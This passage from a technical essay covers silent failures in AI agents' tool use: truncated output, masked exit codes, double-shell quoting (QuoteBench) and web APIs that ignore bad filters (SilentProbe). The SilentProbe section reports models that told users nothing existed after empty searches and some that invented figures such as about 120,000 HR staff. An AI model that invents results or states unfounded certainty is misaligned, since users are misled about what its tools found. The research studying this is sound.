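CircleCI was testing its own product, and it measured the pages rather than the agent's work, so Steyert-Woods has no figures on whether Claude now completes more tasks. The post describes Claude as succeeding at "a degraded version of the task" before the change, which is plausible, but it gives no example of a task that went wrong. The 40-line cutoff is also specific to one model, and another might stop at 20, but putting the most useful text first helps wherever the cutoff falls.

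Under the new order, a warning that appears only in the longer explanation, such as a note that the command can't be undone, is even more likely to be cut off. Such a warning belongs in the one-line description or next to the option that makes the command dangerous.

### Cuts made by the harness

An agent that adds `head` chooses to shorten the output, but it may not know when the harness shortens it. Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, studied an agent that diagnoses faults from records of Linux system activity. Its harness cut long JSON results at a fixed number of characters. Over 720 runs, it cut 3,827 of 11,189 results, although even the largest prompt filled less than 6% of the context window. Among the cut results, a list near the start reached the model in 99.3% of calls, while a later list reached it in only 4.7%.

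In a controlled test, the agent named the faulty process in all 15 runs with cut results and in 14 of 15 with complete results, but it needed a median of 68 tool calls with the cuts and 53 without them. The process was so active that the agent could find it in other ways. In a record from a real deployment, the evidence was in the later list and the faulty process didn't stand out elsewhere. The agent succeeded in three of six runs with complete results and in none of five with cut ones. These are too few runs to determine how much the cuts reduce accuracy. Still, a warning that a program prints once, at the end, is more like the second case, because the agent has no other way to learn of it.

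### Errors that appear only in the browser

Much of a website's code runs in the visitor's browser, which shows errors in a console of its own. This line creates a faulty page:

`echo '<h1>Shop</h1><script>loadPrices()</script>' > index.html`

The script calls `loadPrices`, a function that doesn't exist. If someone serves the folder with `python3 -m http.server 8000` and runs `curl localhost:8000` in a second terminal, the page arrives without an error, because `curl` doesn't run scripts. A browser shows the heading as usual, and the error appears only in its console. Inspect's screen footer caused a similar problem for agents monitoring detached runs.

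The developers of Next.js, a framework for building websites, found that agents missed errors their users could see (Liu, 2026, *Building Next.js for an agentic future*). Users would see an error in the browser and ask their agent to "fix the error", but the agent would fetch the page's HTML and find nothing wrong.

Since version 16.2, released in March 2026, Next.js has printed browser errors in the terminal by default during development. It left out warnings at release, but the Next.js page *logging*, updated in October, lists both warnings and errors as the default. Each message includes the file and line number. Since version 16.3, the terminal and build logs have also shown some of the suggested fixes from the on-screen error panel.

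Other web development tools have added similar features. Rsbuild's *dev.browserLogs* describes forwarding that is on by default. Vite's *Server Options* describes forwarding that turns on when Vite detects a coding agent, so a user whose agent Vite doesn't recognise has to turn it on by hand.

Forwarding works only while a browser has the page open. In Rsbuild, a script in the page listens for errors and sends them to the development server. If the agent only fetches the page with `curl`, that script never runs, and the terminal shows none of these errors, just as it would for a working page. The agent can avoid this by loading the page in a browser with a tool such as `agent-browser`, which can also read the console. Next.js 16.3 supports this tool.

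### Making cuts and warnings visible

For structured output, the simplest remedy is to return warnings as part of the result. If `gh` did this, its JSON could look like this:

`{"total": 412, "truncated": true, "warnings": [], "issues": [...]}`

The short fields should come before the long list, because a harness that truncates output from the end would otherwise remove them first. Even with this order, an agent that extracts only `issues` would miss the warnings.

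For plain text, the harness can mark the cut and explain how to get the rest. The model is free to ignore the marker, as tianpan.co's *Silent Tool Truncation* points out, but most agents evidently didn't when it came with advice, such as searching with `grep`. In the 600 runs that Kumar and Pandey studied, which contained 518 markers, 76.9% of the agents' next actions after a marker with advice narrowed the request, compared with 44.0% after a bare marker. Only 50 markers were bare, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

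The harness in *SWE-Pruner* (2026) has a good message for truncated output. When an output reaches 10,000 characters, the harness returns the first and last 5,000, with a message saying that the output was too long and suggesting that the agent send it to a file and search there. Keeping the end also preserves any warning on the last line. `head` doesn't mark that it has cut anything, but an agent can save the full output to a file first and run `wc -l` on it to count the lines.

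A full log on disk helps only if the harness saves one and the agent opens it. In *The 20k-40k character loss zone for the Shell tool*, a forum post from 2026, a user reports that Cursor's command-line agent cuts output at 20,000 characters but saves the full output to a file only when it reaches 40,000. For outputs between those lengths, the text that was cut would be lost. The user is relying on what their own agents told them, so the claim needs checking.

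Agents also leave files unopened. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) gave agents 158 questions to answer with a chemistry simulator. When the simulator's report arrived as a file with a table of contents, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 left it unopened in 42% to 60% of runs. They mostly read a data file they had set up themselves instead. It gave the same values with more digits, which the models often cut off rather than rounding. With the simulation held fixed, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by 9.4 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped the report in about one run in ten. Telling the GPT models to answer from the report almost eliminated the problem. A warning in a saved log needs a similar prompt, such as a line in the short result that mentions the warning and gives the log's path.

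Complete logs matter to supervisors as well. *Harness or Model?* (2026) describes a test of whether a lower limit on tool output would change an agent's costs. The logs kept only 2,000-character previews of each result, so nobody could tell afterwards whether the limit had ever taken effect. A supervisor with such logs also can't tell what the agent missed. Recording each output's original length and every cut made to it would take very little space.

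Giving the agent everything would bury the warnings in other text. *SWE-Pruner Pro* (2026) reports that removing irrelevant lines from tool output raised one model's success rate at fixing real software bugs by 3.8%. In *Squeez*, Kovács (2026) trained a small model to keep only the lines that answer a given question. Choosing lines by relevance is better than cutting at a fixed length, but a warning often concerns something the agent didn't ask about, so a relevance filter could drop it too.

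*Shape Tool Output For Agents* recommends a short summary that puts failures first and notes what it leaves out, with the full log saved to disk. The summary could list each distinct warning once, with a count. If a build printed the same notice about outdated code 200 times, the notice would take up one line, and a single warning about a skipped database update would still be visible.

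## Exit codes that report success when the result is wrong: QuoteBench

An agent that misses a warning still gets an exit code, or at least a success or failure result that its harness bases on one. That code can be zero even when the work went wrong. Some programs are designed to return zero after a failure, as Inspect does when one of its tasks ends in an error. More often, the program returns the correct failure code, but the rest of the command line discards it.

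### Failures lost in a pipeline

Every program in a pipeline returns an exit code, but by default the shell reports only the last one, according to GNU's *Pipelines*, a section of the Bash manual. This line prints an error message and then 0:

`ls /nowhere | tail -5; echo $?`

`ls` failed, but `tail` had no trouble reading its empty output, so the whole line counts as a success.

Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, recorded this in Claude Code. They planted small bugs in pyflow, a program that analyses Python code, and asked two Claude models to fix them. pyflow's instruction file for agents gave `pytest tests/ifds` as a test command, but the developers had since moved that folder, so pytest found no tests and exited with an error. Every agent that ran the command piped its output through `tail` or `head`. In 64 of 80 runs, at least one such call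 ran no tests, and Claude Code marked none of these calls as errors.

In 19 of its 40 runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 first checked its fix with an outdated command that tested nothing. The harm was small because the output still showed that the folder was missing, and Sonnet later ran real tests every time. The two models fixed the bug in 79 of the 80 runs, and the outdated command added about two tool calls to each Sonnet run. Sonnet told users about the missing folder in 17 of 20 final reports when the task named the broken function, but in none of 20 when the task was vague.

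A filter that keeps only the data can remove the message as well as the code. In an example from CLI Agent Spec's *Exit Code Masking in Shell Pipelines*, a tool that lists users hits a rate limit, returns 1 and prints a JSON error. The agent pipes this into `jq` and concludes that there are no users. The filter in that example, `.data[].id`, would actually make `jq` fail, because it can't loop over a missing list. But counting the entries has the effect described:

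`(echo '{"ok": false, "error": "RATE_LIMITED"}'; exit 1) | jq '.data | length'`

This prints 0 and exits with code 0, because `jq` gives a missing value a length of 0. CLI Agent Spec recommends saving the tool's output and checking its `ok` field before extracting anything.

Bash can also report the failure itself. With the option `pipefail`, a pipeline returns the code of the rightmost command that failed, or zero if none did. Mehtiyev and colleagues suggest it for harnesses but didn't test it. It would have worked for `pytest | tail`, but it causes false alarms with `head`:

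`bash -c 'set -o pipefail; yes | head -1'; echo $?`

`yes` prints `y` repeatedly until something stops it. `head` takes one line and exits, and the system then kills `yes` with signal 13 for writing to a pipe that has no reader. The command normally prints `y` and then 141, although nothing went wrong. Agents use `head` so often that a harness with `pipefail` always on would need to recognise exit code 141.

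### "|| true" and codes that don't mean failure

The shell runs a command after `||` only if the one before it fails, and `true` does nothing except return zero, so `ls /nowhere || true` always returns zero. To the caller, a zero means "continue executing", according to Hack MySQL's *Command-line Interface Antipatterns*, and many scripts stop at the first non-zero code. Script authors add `|| true` so that a script continues after a failure it can safely ignore, such as trying to delete a file that is already gone.

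Search commands often need this because `grep` returns 1 when it finds no match and 2 when an error occurs, according to GNU. But `|| true` erases both codes:

`grep ERROR /nowhere || true`

If the agent also discards standard error, a mistyped file name looks like a log without errors. `grep -q`, which returns only an exit code and prints no matches, exits with zero if it finds a match, even if it couldn't read one of the other files.

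CLI Agent Spec's *Unix Naming Conventions for Agent-Facing CLIs* lists non-zero codes for ordinary outcomes among the conventions new tools should drop, because an agent may retry a command that worked. Existing tools can't easily change, because scripts rely on their codes. Claude Code's list of exceptions covers `grep` and `diff`, but a program's name isn't always enough to tell whether a non-zero code means failure. For example, `jq -e` returns 1 if its result is false or missing. That is harmless in a search, as Anthropic describes it, but it is a failure if the agent is checking an `ok` field. Claude Code treats the code as a failure in both cases.

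Some designers propose more detailed exit codes, which could distinguish these cases but can't help when a program correctly carries out an instruction that differs from the one the agent wrote.

### How a second shell changes a command

Before Bash runs a command, it interprets some of the characters in it. A `$` inserts a value, for example, and a `>` sends output to a file. Single quotes turn all of this off. Double quotes leave the dollar sign, the backtick and the backslash active, according to GNU's *Double Quotes*. An agent that wants to save a price can therefore write:

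`echo 'Price: $5' > price.txt`

The file then contains `Price: $5`, as intended. Now suppose that some tool wraps the agent's command in double quotes and hands it to another shell:

`bash -c "echo 'Price: $5' > price.txt"`

The outer shell reads everything after `-c` from left to right:

| Characters | What the outer shell does | What the inner shell receives |
|---|---|---|
| `"` | Starts a double-quoted string | Nothing |
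| `echo` and a space | Copies them | The same |
| `'` | Copies it, since a single quote is ordinary text inside double quotes | `'` |
| `Price:` and a space | Copies them | The same |
| `$5` | Inserts the shell's fifth argument, which doesn't exist | Nothing |
| `'` | Copies it | `'` |
| `> price.txt` with the space before it | Copies them, since `>` is ordinary text inside quotes | The same |
| `"` | Ends the string | Nothing |

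The inner shell receives `echo 'Price: ' > price.txt`, runs it without difficulty and returns zero. The file contains no price.

The correct command depends on how many shells will parse it. Writing `\$5` instead of `$5` solves the problem when the wrapper is present, because the outer shell removes the backslash and passes on the dollar sign. But without the wrapper, the single quotes preserve the backslash, and the file contains `Price: \$5`.

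Text without any unusual characters can break too. The wrapper turns `echo "hello world"` into `bash -c "echo "hello world""`, which prints only `hello` and also returns zero. The agent's first double quote ends the wrapper's string, so `world` becomes a separate argument that the inner command never uses.

Commands for remote machines often pass through two shells. According to OpenBSD's *ssh* manual, the remote login program `ssh` joins the words of a command with spaces and sends the result to the server. If an agent runs `ssh server echo 'Price: $5'`, the local shell removes the single quotes, so the remote shell expands `$5` instead of printing it. Commands run inside containers and automated builds can have the same problem. An agent that writes the `ssh` command itself can see that a second shell is involved, but if another tool wraps the command later, the agent's record shows only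 the command it wrote.

### The same reply with and without the extra shell

*QuoteBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) measured how much damage such a wrapper does. It has 56 tasks in 14 families, such as writing a file, renaming files, editing JSON and recording a change in Git. Each family has one easy task and three whose text contains awkward characters. One task asks for a file containing backslashes, both kinds of quotes, a line break and the literal text `$(pwd)`, which a badly quoted command would replace with the name of the current folder.

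The model gets one attempt and replies with a single Bash command. The benchmark runs it in a fresh folder and checks the exact final state, down to the bytes in a file or the changes in a Git history. It ignores the exit code and accepts any command that produces the right state. To test these checks, Li and colleagues damaged correct results in 197 ways, and the checks rejected every damaged result.

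Each model answered every task under two prompts that differ by one sentence. One prompt said that Bash would run the reply directly, and the other that a tool would first insert the reply between the double quotes of `bash -c "..."`. Li and colleagues then ran every stored reply both directly and through the wrapper. Because the reply stays the same in each pair of runs, only the extra shell can explain a difference. This table gives the percentage of tasks passed:

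| Model | Not told, run directly | Not told, extra shell | Told, extra shell | Told, run directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6 | 30.4 | 91.1 | 55.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0 | 28.6 | 89.3 | 50.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4 | 30.4 | 89.3 | 42.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.2 | 25.0 | 80.4 | 33.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.4 | 28.6 | 58.9 | 67.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1 | 26.8 | 57.1 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.7 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 83.9 |
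| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78.6 | 19.6 | 14.3 | 80.4 |

When models wrote their replies without knowing about the wrapper, the extra shell lowered success by 55.4 to 73.2 percentage points. Of the 415 replies that worked when run directly, only 123 still worked through the extra shell. Success on the easy tasks alone fell by 28.6 to 57.1 points, so the awkward characters don't account for all of the loss. When Li and colleagues sent the same replies through a real `ssh` connection, the losses were identical for seven of the eight models and differed by one task for the other.

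Telling the models about the wrapper recovered 30.4 to 60.7 points for six of the eight. Qwen3.5-27B gained nothing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite lost 5.4 points. The six that improved had rewritten their commands for the wrapper. When those commands were run directly, their pass rates were 28.6 to 64.3 points lower than those of the commands the same models wrote without knowing about the wrapper, because a correction for a second shell, like the backslash in `\$5`, is a mistake when there is only one.

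Stronger models released since these tests would probably do little better without knowing about the wrapper, because they can't correct for a shell they have no reason to expect. In a larger set of runs with different amounts of reasoning, agents that didn't know about the wrapper passed only 23.2% to 33.9% of tasks. Once they knew about it, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 passed all 56 tasks with enough reasoning.

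### Why GPT-5.6 Sol's score barely changes

An ordinary evaluation would give each model accurate instructions for its environment and report one score. GPT-5.6 Sol would pass 53 of 56 tasks without the wrapper and 51 with it, a drop of 3.6 percentage points. Someone comparing those scores would reasonably conclude that the extra shell makes little difference.

The small drop combines two large changes. Running the 53 successful replies and the three failures through the wrapper leaves 17 successes. Telling the model about the wrapper and asking for new replies brings the number back up to 51:

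51 − 53 = (17 − 53) + (51 − 17)

The loss is 64.3 percentage points of the 56 tasks and the gain is 60.7, leaving the visible gap of 3.6. The score of 51 is accurate for a system that tells the model about the wrapper. If a company adds a wrapper without updating the prompt, the relevant number is 17.

A single score can also lead someone to choose the wrong model. Gemini 3.5 Flash beats GPT-5.6 Sol by one task without the wrapper, but trails it by 18 tasks with a wrapper that is disclosed to both models.

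More reasoning can shrink the visible gap without making a model's ordinary commands any safer in a different environment. For Claude Opus 4.8, the gap fell from 48.2 points at the lowest reasoning setting to 3.6 at the highest, as the model became much better at following a description of its environment. Over the same range, the damage to replies written without knowledge of the wrapper grew from 58.9 to 67.9 points.

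### How many failures return zero

Li and colleagues counted misleading exit codes in a separate set of runs without the extra shell. Six models wrote 8,736 commands, half as plain text and half through the structured tool calls that many agents use. The researchers ran each command with both the Linux and the macOS versions of the standard tools. Across the four combinations of command format and toolset, 23.4% to 47.0% of the failing commands returned exit code zero, so a benchmark that relied only on exit codes would have scored them as correct.

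The models rarely failed in these runs, so silent failures were only about 1.2% of all executions. The rate is probably lower in ordinary work, because most QuoteBench tasks deliberately contain difficult text. The share could be different for commands damaged by a second shell. Some of those fail visibly, such as when a missing quote causes a syntax error, while others fail silently, as in the example of the missing price.

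### What QuoteBench leaves out, and the available fixes

QuoteBench allows the model only one turn. A working agent that gets a syntax error can correct its command, so the benchmark overstates how many of these failures would remain at the end of a task. An agent is less likely to recover after an exit code of zero, unless it reads the file back or runs a test that depends on the file. The benchmark also doesn't estimate how often agents encounter a hidden second shell. Li and colleagues kept 17 public bug reports for their survey of quoting failures, and five of those involved a hidden second shell.

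The prompts also rule out helper scripts, which agents often use to get around quoting problems. When the researchers saved each reply as a temporary script and ran that instead, all 292 commands that the wrapper had broken worked again. Escaping each reply, by adding the quotes and backslashes that make the outer shell pass it on unchanged, also fixed all 292. Python's `shlex.quote` function does this escaping in one call. Neither fix repaired the 33 commands that had been wrong from the start.

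A harness that adds the wrapper can therefore prevent the damage with almost no extra work. If a build service or remote system adds it, the agent can put its commands in a script file, or the agent's developers can describe the wrapper in the prompt. The description has to be accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 17 of 56 tasks when it expected no wrapper, but only 10 when it expected single quotes around its reply and the wrapper used double quotes.

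Replacing shell commands with structured fields made two models less reliable in a small trial. They completed 25 of 36 tasks by filling in fields such as a file name and its contents, compared with 35 of 36 using ordinary Bash commands. Ten of the 11 failures left the wrong final state, most often because the model had copied the markers around the requested text into the text itself.

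## Web APIs that answer a misunderstood query with success: SilentProbe

An extra shell alters a command before the program receives it. A request to a web API, the interface through which programs get data from an online service, can arrive exactly as the agent wrote it and still go wrong, because the server doesn't recognise one of the values in it. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, give an example from a commercial people-search service. They searched for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees and changed only the way they wrote the two conditions:

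| Seniority | Number of employees | Records found |
|---|---|---|
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | Left out | 160,884 |

All four responses had status 200 (success) and no error message. The service uses the term `vp` and expects a comma in a range. It has no records under `vice_president`, so it returned nothing, and an agent could conclude that companies of this size have no vice presidents. When the service received `51-200`, it ignored the range and searched companies of every size, so the last two counts are identical.

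The ignored range is harder to notice than a result of zero, which is suspicious because some companies of this size must have vice presidents. The result of 160,884 is believable, and the records describe real vice presidents, though more than four-fifths of them work at companies of the wrong size. To find the mistake, the agent would have to check the size of each company or repeat the search without the range.

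### The three-call comparison

Li and colleagues automated this kind of comparison. For each parameter they make one call without it, one with a valid value and one with a slightly wrong value that a language model might plausibly write, such as a synonym or a different range format. They then compare the number of results and the identities of the first five:

| Response to the wrong value | Verdict |
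|---|---|
| An error | Honest failure |
| Same results as the valid value | The server understood it |
| No results, although the valid value has some | Silent failure |
| Same results as leaving the parameter out | Silent failure: the server ignored it |
| Any other results | Silent failure: the server read it as something else |

Live databases change between calls, so SilentProbe sends the first call twice to measure how much the count drifts. One count fell from 3,216,043 to 3,216,042 between the two calls. SilentProbe also excludes any parameter whose valid value doesn't change the results. This rule leaves out parameters that the server always ignores, so the test probably undercounts silent failures.

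### Constraints in prose and in schemas

Developers often describe a web API in a standard format called OpenAPI. The description includes a schema, a machine-readable statement of which parameters the API accepts and what values they can take. A developer can put the accepted values in the schema or mention them in a sentence. These two lines describe the same imaginary parameter:

`{"type": "string", "description": "Seniority level, e.g. 'vp'"}`

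`{"type": "string", "enum": ["junior", "senior", "vp"]}`

The first line allows any string, including `vice_president`, so only a reader could suspect a problem. The second line lets software reject that value before it reaches the database.

Li and colleagues examined 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public API descriptions. Only 15.2% of the parameters had a constraint that software can check, and 7.5% had a list of accepted values. These figures overstate the problem, because some parameters, such as search phrases, have nothing to constrain. Better evidence is that 40.1% of the descriptions stated at least one constraint only in prose, but only 0.3% of the parameters listed their accepted values only in prose. That rate was 2.4% in a second collection of descriptions, which were written for agents, perhaps because people write more of those by hand, while many public descriptions are generated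 from code.

The researchers then sent 219 wrong values to live services from 27 vendors. The servers interpreted 47 of them correctly. Of the rest, all 111 that broke a checkable constraint produced an error, while 44 of the 61 that broke a constraint stated only in prose failed silently. One vendor's services returned errors for all 12 values that broke checkable constraints and failed silently on all 12 that broke prose constraints, so the difference can't be explained entirely by some vendors being careless.

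All these calls went through Monid, a company that gives agents access to many vendors' data services through one account. Monid checks each request against the schema, and it raised 110 of the 111 errors itself before the request reached the vendor. The experiment therefore shows that enforcing a schema catches these mistakes, but not that vendors enforce their own schemas. An agent that calls a vendor directly may get no such check.

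All four authors disclose that they work for Monid. They point out that the results are unflattering to the vendors behind Monid, but Monid sells a checking layer and so benefits from a finding that such a layer catches what vendors miss. The audit of public descriptions doesn't depend on Monid, and the authors have released their code and a record of every call. The live sample covers only read-only services that cost two cents or less per call, and three vendors account for more than half of the silent failures in the paper's breakdown. The 44 out of 61 is good evidence that the problem exists, but it is not an estimate for web APIs in general.

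Dip and colleagues tested 15 public research databases without using Monid and found similar behaviour in 11 of them. When they sent a filter under a plausible but wrong name, ten databases returned the unfiltered count at least once, with no warning. ChEMBL, a database of molecules used in drug research, returned a count of 2,921,148 instead of 4,225. An eleventh database silently returned fewer records than requested. Crossref, OpenAlex and openFDA rejected every faulty request, so strict checking is practical for a large public service.

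### What twelve models told their users

Li and colleagues tested how agents use such services by giving twelve models from eight families tasks in everyday English, such as finding people who work in human resources. The models had to fill in a `department` parameter described only as "Person department(s), e.g. 'executive'." The service accepts at least 17 terms, including `hr` and `it`, but returns nothing for `human_resources` or `security`. In 88 attempts, no model found an accepted term.

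When the description listed every value in a sentence, the same models missed on only 9 of 178 attempts. Asked for vice presidents, they correctly chose `executive` in 20 of 22 cases. This service returns nothing for `vp`, the term that worked in the opening example, so what an agent learns from one service can mislead it on another.

The researchers also let the models read the real responses and search again before answering. In 94 of these conversations, the last search returned nothing. The models tried another value in 11 of them (12%), and none of these retries succeeded. In their final answers, the models told the user there was nothing to find in 41% of the 94 conversations and invented a figure in 12%. One answer was "There are no people working in engineering roles at US companies." Another put the number of human resources staff at about 120,000, although the tool had returned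 no number. The models didn't deny that people existed when a search returned real records.

The 12% counts only the models that tried again, so it understates how many suspected a problem. Most answers contained some caution, and one from an Anthropic model suggested that the department value might be wrong. But a cautious answer still leaves the user to find the problem, usually without having seen the query. In 26 of the 94 conversations, the model said without any caution that no such people existed. Several of the models were fairly old, including DeepSeek V3.1. Newer ones may report an empty result more carefully, but they can't consult a list that the vendor hasn't published.

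The retries failed because the models tried synonyms. One tried "information security", then "security", then "cybersecurity", but the accepted term was `it`. Another, searching for engineers, dropped the filter and received 42,619,384 unfiltered records. Reporting that number would have repeated the ignored-range failure, this time because the model itself had removed the filter.

### Listing the accepted values

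When Li and colleagues listed the accepted departments in the schema and changed nothing else, failures fell from 88 of 88 to 0 of 89. The list works mostly by guiding what the model writes. Across the experiments, only 3 of 395 calls used a value outside a list in the schema. A server or gateway that enforces the list would reject those calls.

This experiment counts a search as fixed if it no longer fails silently, even if it finds the wrong people. The departments the researchers discovered include no obvious term for engineers, since `engineering` and `technical` both return nothing. A model that must choose from the list might pick `it` or `product` and get records of people who are not engineers.

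The researchers saw this happen at a car-sales service whose description gave the possible conditions as "used or new", although the service also accepts `cpo` (certified pre-owned). In all 23 attempts to find certified pre-owned cars, the models searched for `used` and received ordinary used cars. The three-call test can't detect this "semantic downgrade", because the request is valid and the server answers it correctly. Adding `cpo` to a list in the schema prevented it, so the list has to include every value the service accepts.

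Some API design guides advise against fixed lists. idealo, a price-comparison company, says they cause compatibility problems when a developer needs to add a value. The UK Health Security Agency's *SHOULD use x-extensible-enum* (2025) recommends a marker for lists that may grow, and Zalando, an online fashion retailer, recommends open-ended lists given through examples. The concern is strongest for responses, where an old program may receive a value it has never seen. A fixed list causes few problems in requests, because adding an option doesn't affect callers who keep using the old ones. An open-ended list can still help a model if it contains every current value, but a single example produced the worst results in *SilentProbe*.

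### Lenient and strict servers

A server that ignores what it doesn't understand follows the robustness principle, an old rule of internet engineering that software should be strict about what it sends and tolerant of what it receives. Thomson and Schinazi (2023), in *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, quote a version that advises programmers, when in doubt, to "discard faulty input silently". They argue that tolerance helped the early internet grow but also hides mistakes, which then become permanent because other software has to accommodate them. They are writing about network protocols, but the same problem arises when a web API ignores a misspelled search filter.

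*Add guideline for invalid query parameters*, from OpenStack, open-source software for running cloud services, recommends that servers reject an unknown parameter with status 400 (bad request). It gives the example of a user who types `?nmae=foo` instead of `?name=foo`. A lenient server would return every item instead of only those named "foo". One developer in the Launchpad bug discussion at first wanted servers to ignore bad parameters, citing the robustness principle, but changed their mind because of cases like this.

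HL7, the organisation behind the health-record exchange standard FHIR, advises servers in a draft of the standard's fifth release to ignore unknown parameters by default, partly because equipment between the client and the server may add some that the client never sent. The server must return a link containing the parameters it used, and the client must check them. A client can send the header `Prefer: handling=strict` to ask for an error instead, but the server doesn't have to comply. In FHIR Chat's *When an invalid query parameter variable is attempted* (2020), one software developer calls ignoring unsupported parameters "dangerous", at least in healthcare.

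The link returned by the people search would have omitted the range, showing that the search had ignored it. A harness could automatically compare every request with its returned link, which is safer than relying on the model to remember to do so.

Neither approach fully solves the `vice_president` problem. In the FHIR draft, a badly formatted value should produce an error, but an unknown code should produce an empty result with an optional warning. Dip and colleagues also count an empty result for an unrecognised value as correct behaviour, whereas Li and colleagues count it as a silent failure. An empty result is reasonable if the server has no complete list of valid codes. But a service with a short, fixed list of seniority levels can detect that `vice_president` will never match and should return an error.

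### ToolUniverse: scientific databases

Scientific agents often reach a database through a wrapper, a small program that calls the database's API and passes on some of the response. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction*, an audit from September 2026, tested such wrappers in ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for agents. The audit sampled 63 databases and other resources. A coding agent compared their documentation, websites, APIs and wrappers to find possible failures, and a second agent ran test queries through ToolUniverse. Two of the authors then checked 198 test cases from 15 of the resources by hand and confirmed 91 failures, 52 of them in the APIs and 25 in the wrappers.

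Missing data was the most common problem. In several cases, a person using the database's website would have seen what the agent missed:

- AMPSphere, a database of antimicrobial peptides, shows on its website how likely each peptide is to kill microbes, but its API omits these predictions.
- The website of ClinicalTrials.gov clearly marks a trial with "No Results Posted". The wrapper returns an empty list and a success status, without that label.
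- The API of BV-BRC, a database of bacteria and viruses, includes quality scores for each genome, but the wrapper removes them.

EMDB holds more than 61,000 molecular structures, but a search returns at most 1,000 entries, so an agent may mistake the first 1,000 for all the matches. The auditors blame relatively few failures on the agent itself. In one of these, the agent searched ClinicalTrials.gov for "FDAAA 801 violations" and found nothing, because the accepted term is "FDAAA 801". That looks much like the `vice_president` failure, and a list of accepted terms might have prevented it.

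The coding agent chose the test cases by looking for likely failures, so the 91 out of 198 is not a failure rate. The auditors also use a broad definition that includes some features the API lacks, such as an analysis that ChIP-Atlas offers only on its website. An agent can't call these missing features, so they can't give it a wrong answer. The audit is most useful as a list of places where information gets lost.

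### Checks in the agent or the harness

Warning a model that a tool may be wrong seems to help less when the model can't check the tool's output. In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a calculator that returned wrong answers, and the models often copied them. Telling the models that the tool could be wrong raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% when it reasoned step by step. A model can redo simple arithmetic, but it can't recount a database it has no other access to. In Dip and colleagues' tests on miscounted records, a general caution left 73.3% of answers wrong, almost as many as no caution.

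A harness can send extra queries to check whether the server applied a filter. The simplest check is to change the filter's value and see whether the count changes. If `51-200` and `201-500` both return a count of 160,884, the server is probably ignoring the range. This check caught 26 of the 28 ignored filter names that Dip and colleagues found in public databases.

A stricter check uses the fact that a condition and its opposite must together cover everything. With the correct range, the people search should give:

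28,417 (51 to 200 employees) + 132,467 (any other size) = 160,884 (all sizes)

If the server ignores the range, both searches on the left return 160,884, and the sum is twice the total. The check requires an API that can search for the opposite of a condition, and every record must have a known company size. It also misses the `vice_president` failure, because no record matches that term and every record matches its opposite, so the sum still equals the total.

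Dip and colleagues tested what a harness should do when this second check fails. When the harness warned the model, 70.1% of answers across seven open models were wrong. Also allowing the model to answer that the count "cannot be determined" reduced this to 18.2%, and withholding the suspicious number reduced it to 1.7%. Withholding the number rarely led to the right answer, because the service still couldn't provide it. The share of correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, and the agents mostly reported that they couldn't determine the count.

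Checking parameter names against the API's published list works better where it applies, because the agent can then correct its request. Dip and colleagues gave agents documentation for nine public databases with one filter name slightly wrong. The name check cut wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.0% and raised correct ones from 3.5% to 70.8%. But when the documentation for iNaturalist, a database of wildlife sightings, gave the right name and the wrong date format, requests passed the check, the database ignored the date, and every answer was wrong.

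## Error messages that ask for steps an agent cannot take

When a tool reports an error, the agent at least has something to react to, unlike after a search that returns the wrong records with a success status. But error messages often include a step for fixing the problem, and some agents have no way to take it. Two examples from real tools:

`Please run: reddit-mcp-buddy --auth`

`Wait before retrying.`

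The first message is written for a reader with a terminal. It comes from Reddit MCP Buddy, a program that gives agents access to the discussion site Reddit. According to its documentation, the `--auth` option starts a command-line setup that stores the user's login details in a file. A programmer can run it in a minute, but an agent in a chat application may have no terminal.

The second message requires the reader to wait. GitHub's tools for agents return it when a caller hits a rate limit, a cap on how many requests it may send in a given time. A person can wait a while and try again, but a model that can only call tools does nothing between calls. Unless one of its tools can wait, it has to call again at once or end its turn.

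Both programs are servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which servers offer tools to agents. If a tool call fails, the server normally returns text and sets a field named `isError` to true. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the standard, describes such errors as "actionable feedback" that lets a model correct itself and retry, but doesn't address whether the model can take the action. Each request identifies the client, the application that connects the model to the server, and lists the MCP features the client supports, but doesn't indicate whether the model can run commands. A coding agent and a chat application can therefore send the same request and get the same advice. MCP also has no standard field for a failure's cause, a retry delay or a next step (Mehan, *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, 2026), so the advice is usually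 a sentence.

### Next steps in 150 MCP servers

*MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (Xu and Wu, 2026) examines 3,001 error messages from the source code of 150 popular MCP servers, with at most 30 messages per server. Nearly all the messages give the cause of the failure, and 949 include a next step. About half of those steps (477) are correct only for some callers, depending, for example, on their tools or permissions.

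The proportion is much higher for credential errors, such as an expired login. Of the 67 next steps in these messages, 62 require a terminal command, a configuration change or a web page. In rate-limit messages, 20 of the 30 next steps are to wait and retry, and none specifies which call to repeat.

OpenAI's Codex agents sorted the messages, so the exact counts depend on a model's judgement. The survey also counts messages in the code, not how often agents receive them. More importantly, the server had a tool that could make the repair in only 12 of the 62 credential cases, and those 12 came from five servers. In the other 50, an agent limited to the server's tools needs a person's help, however well worded the message is.

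### A terminal command after an expired login

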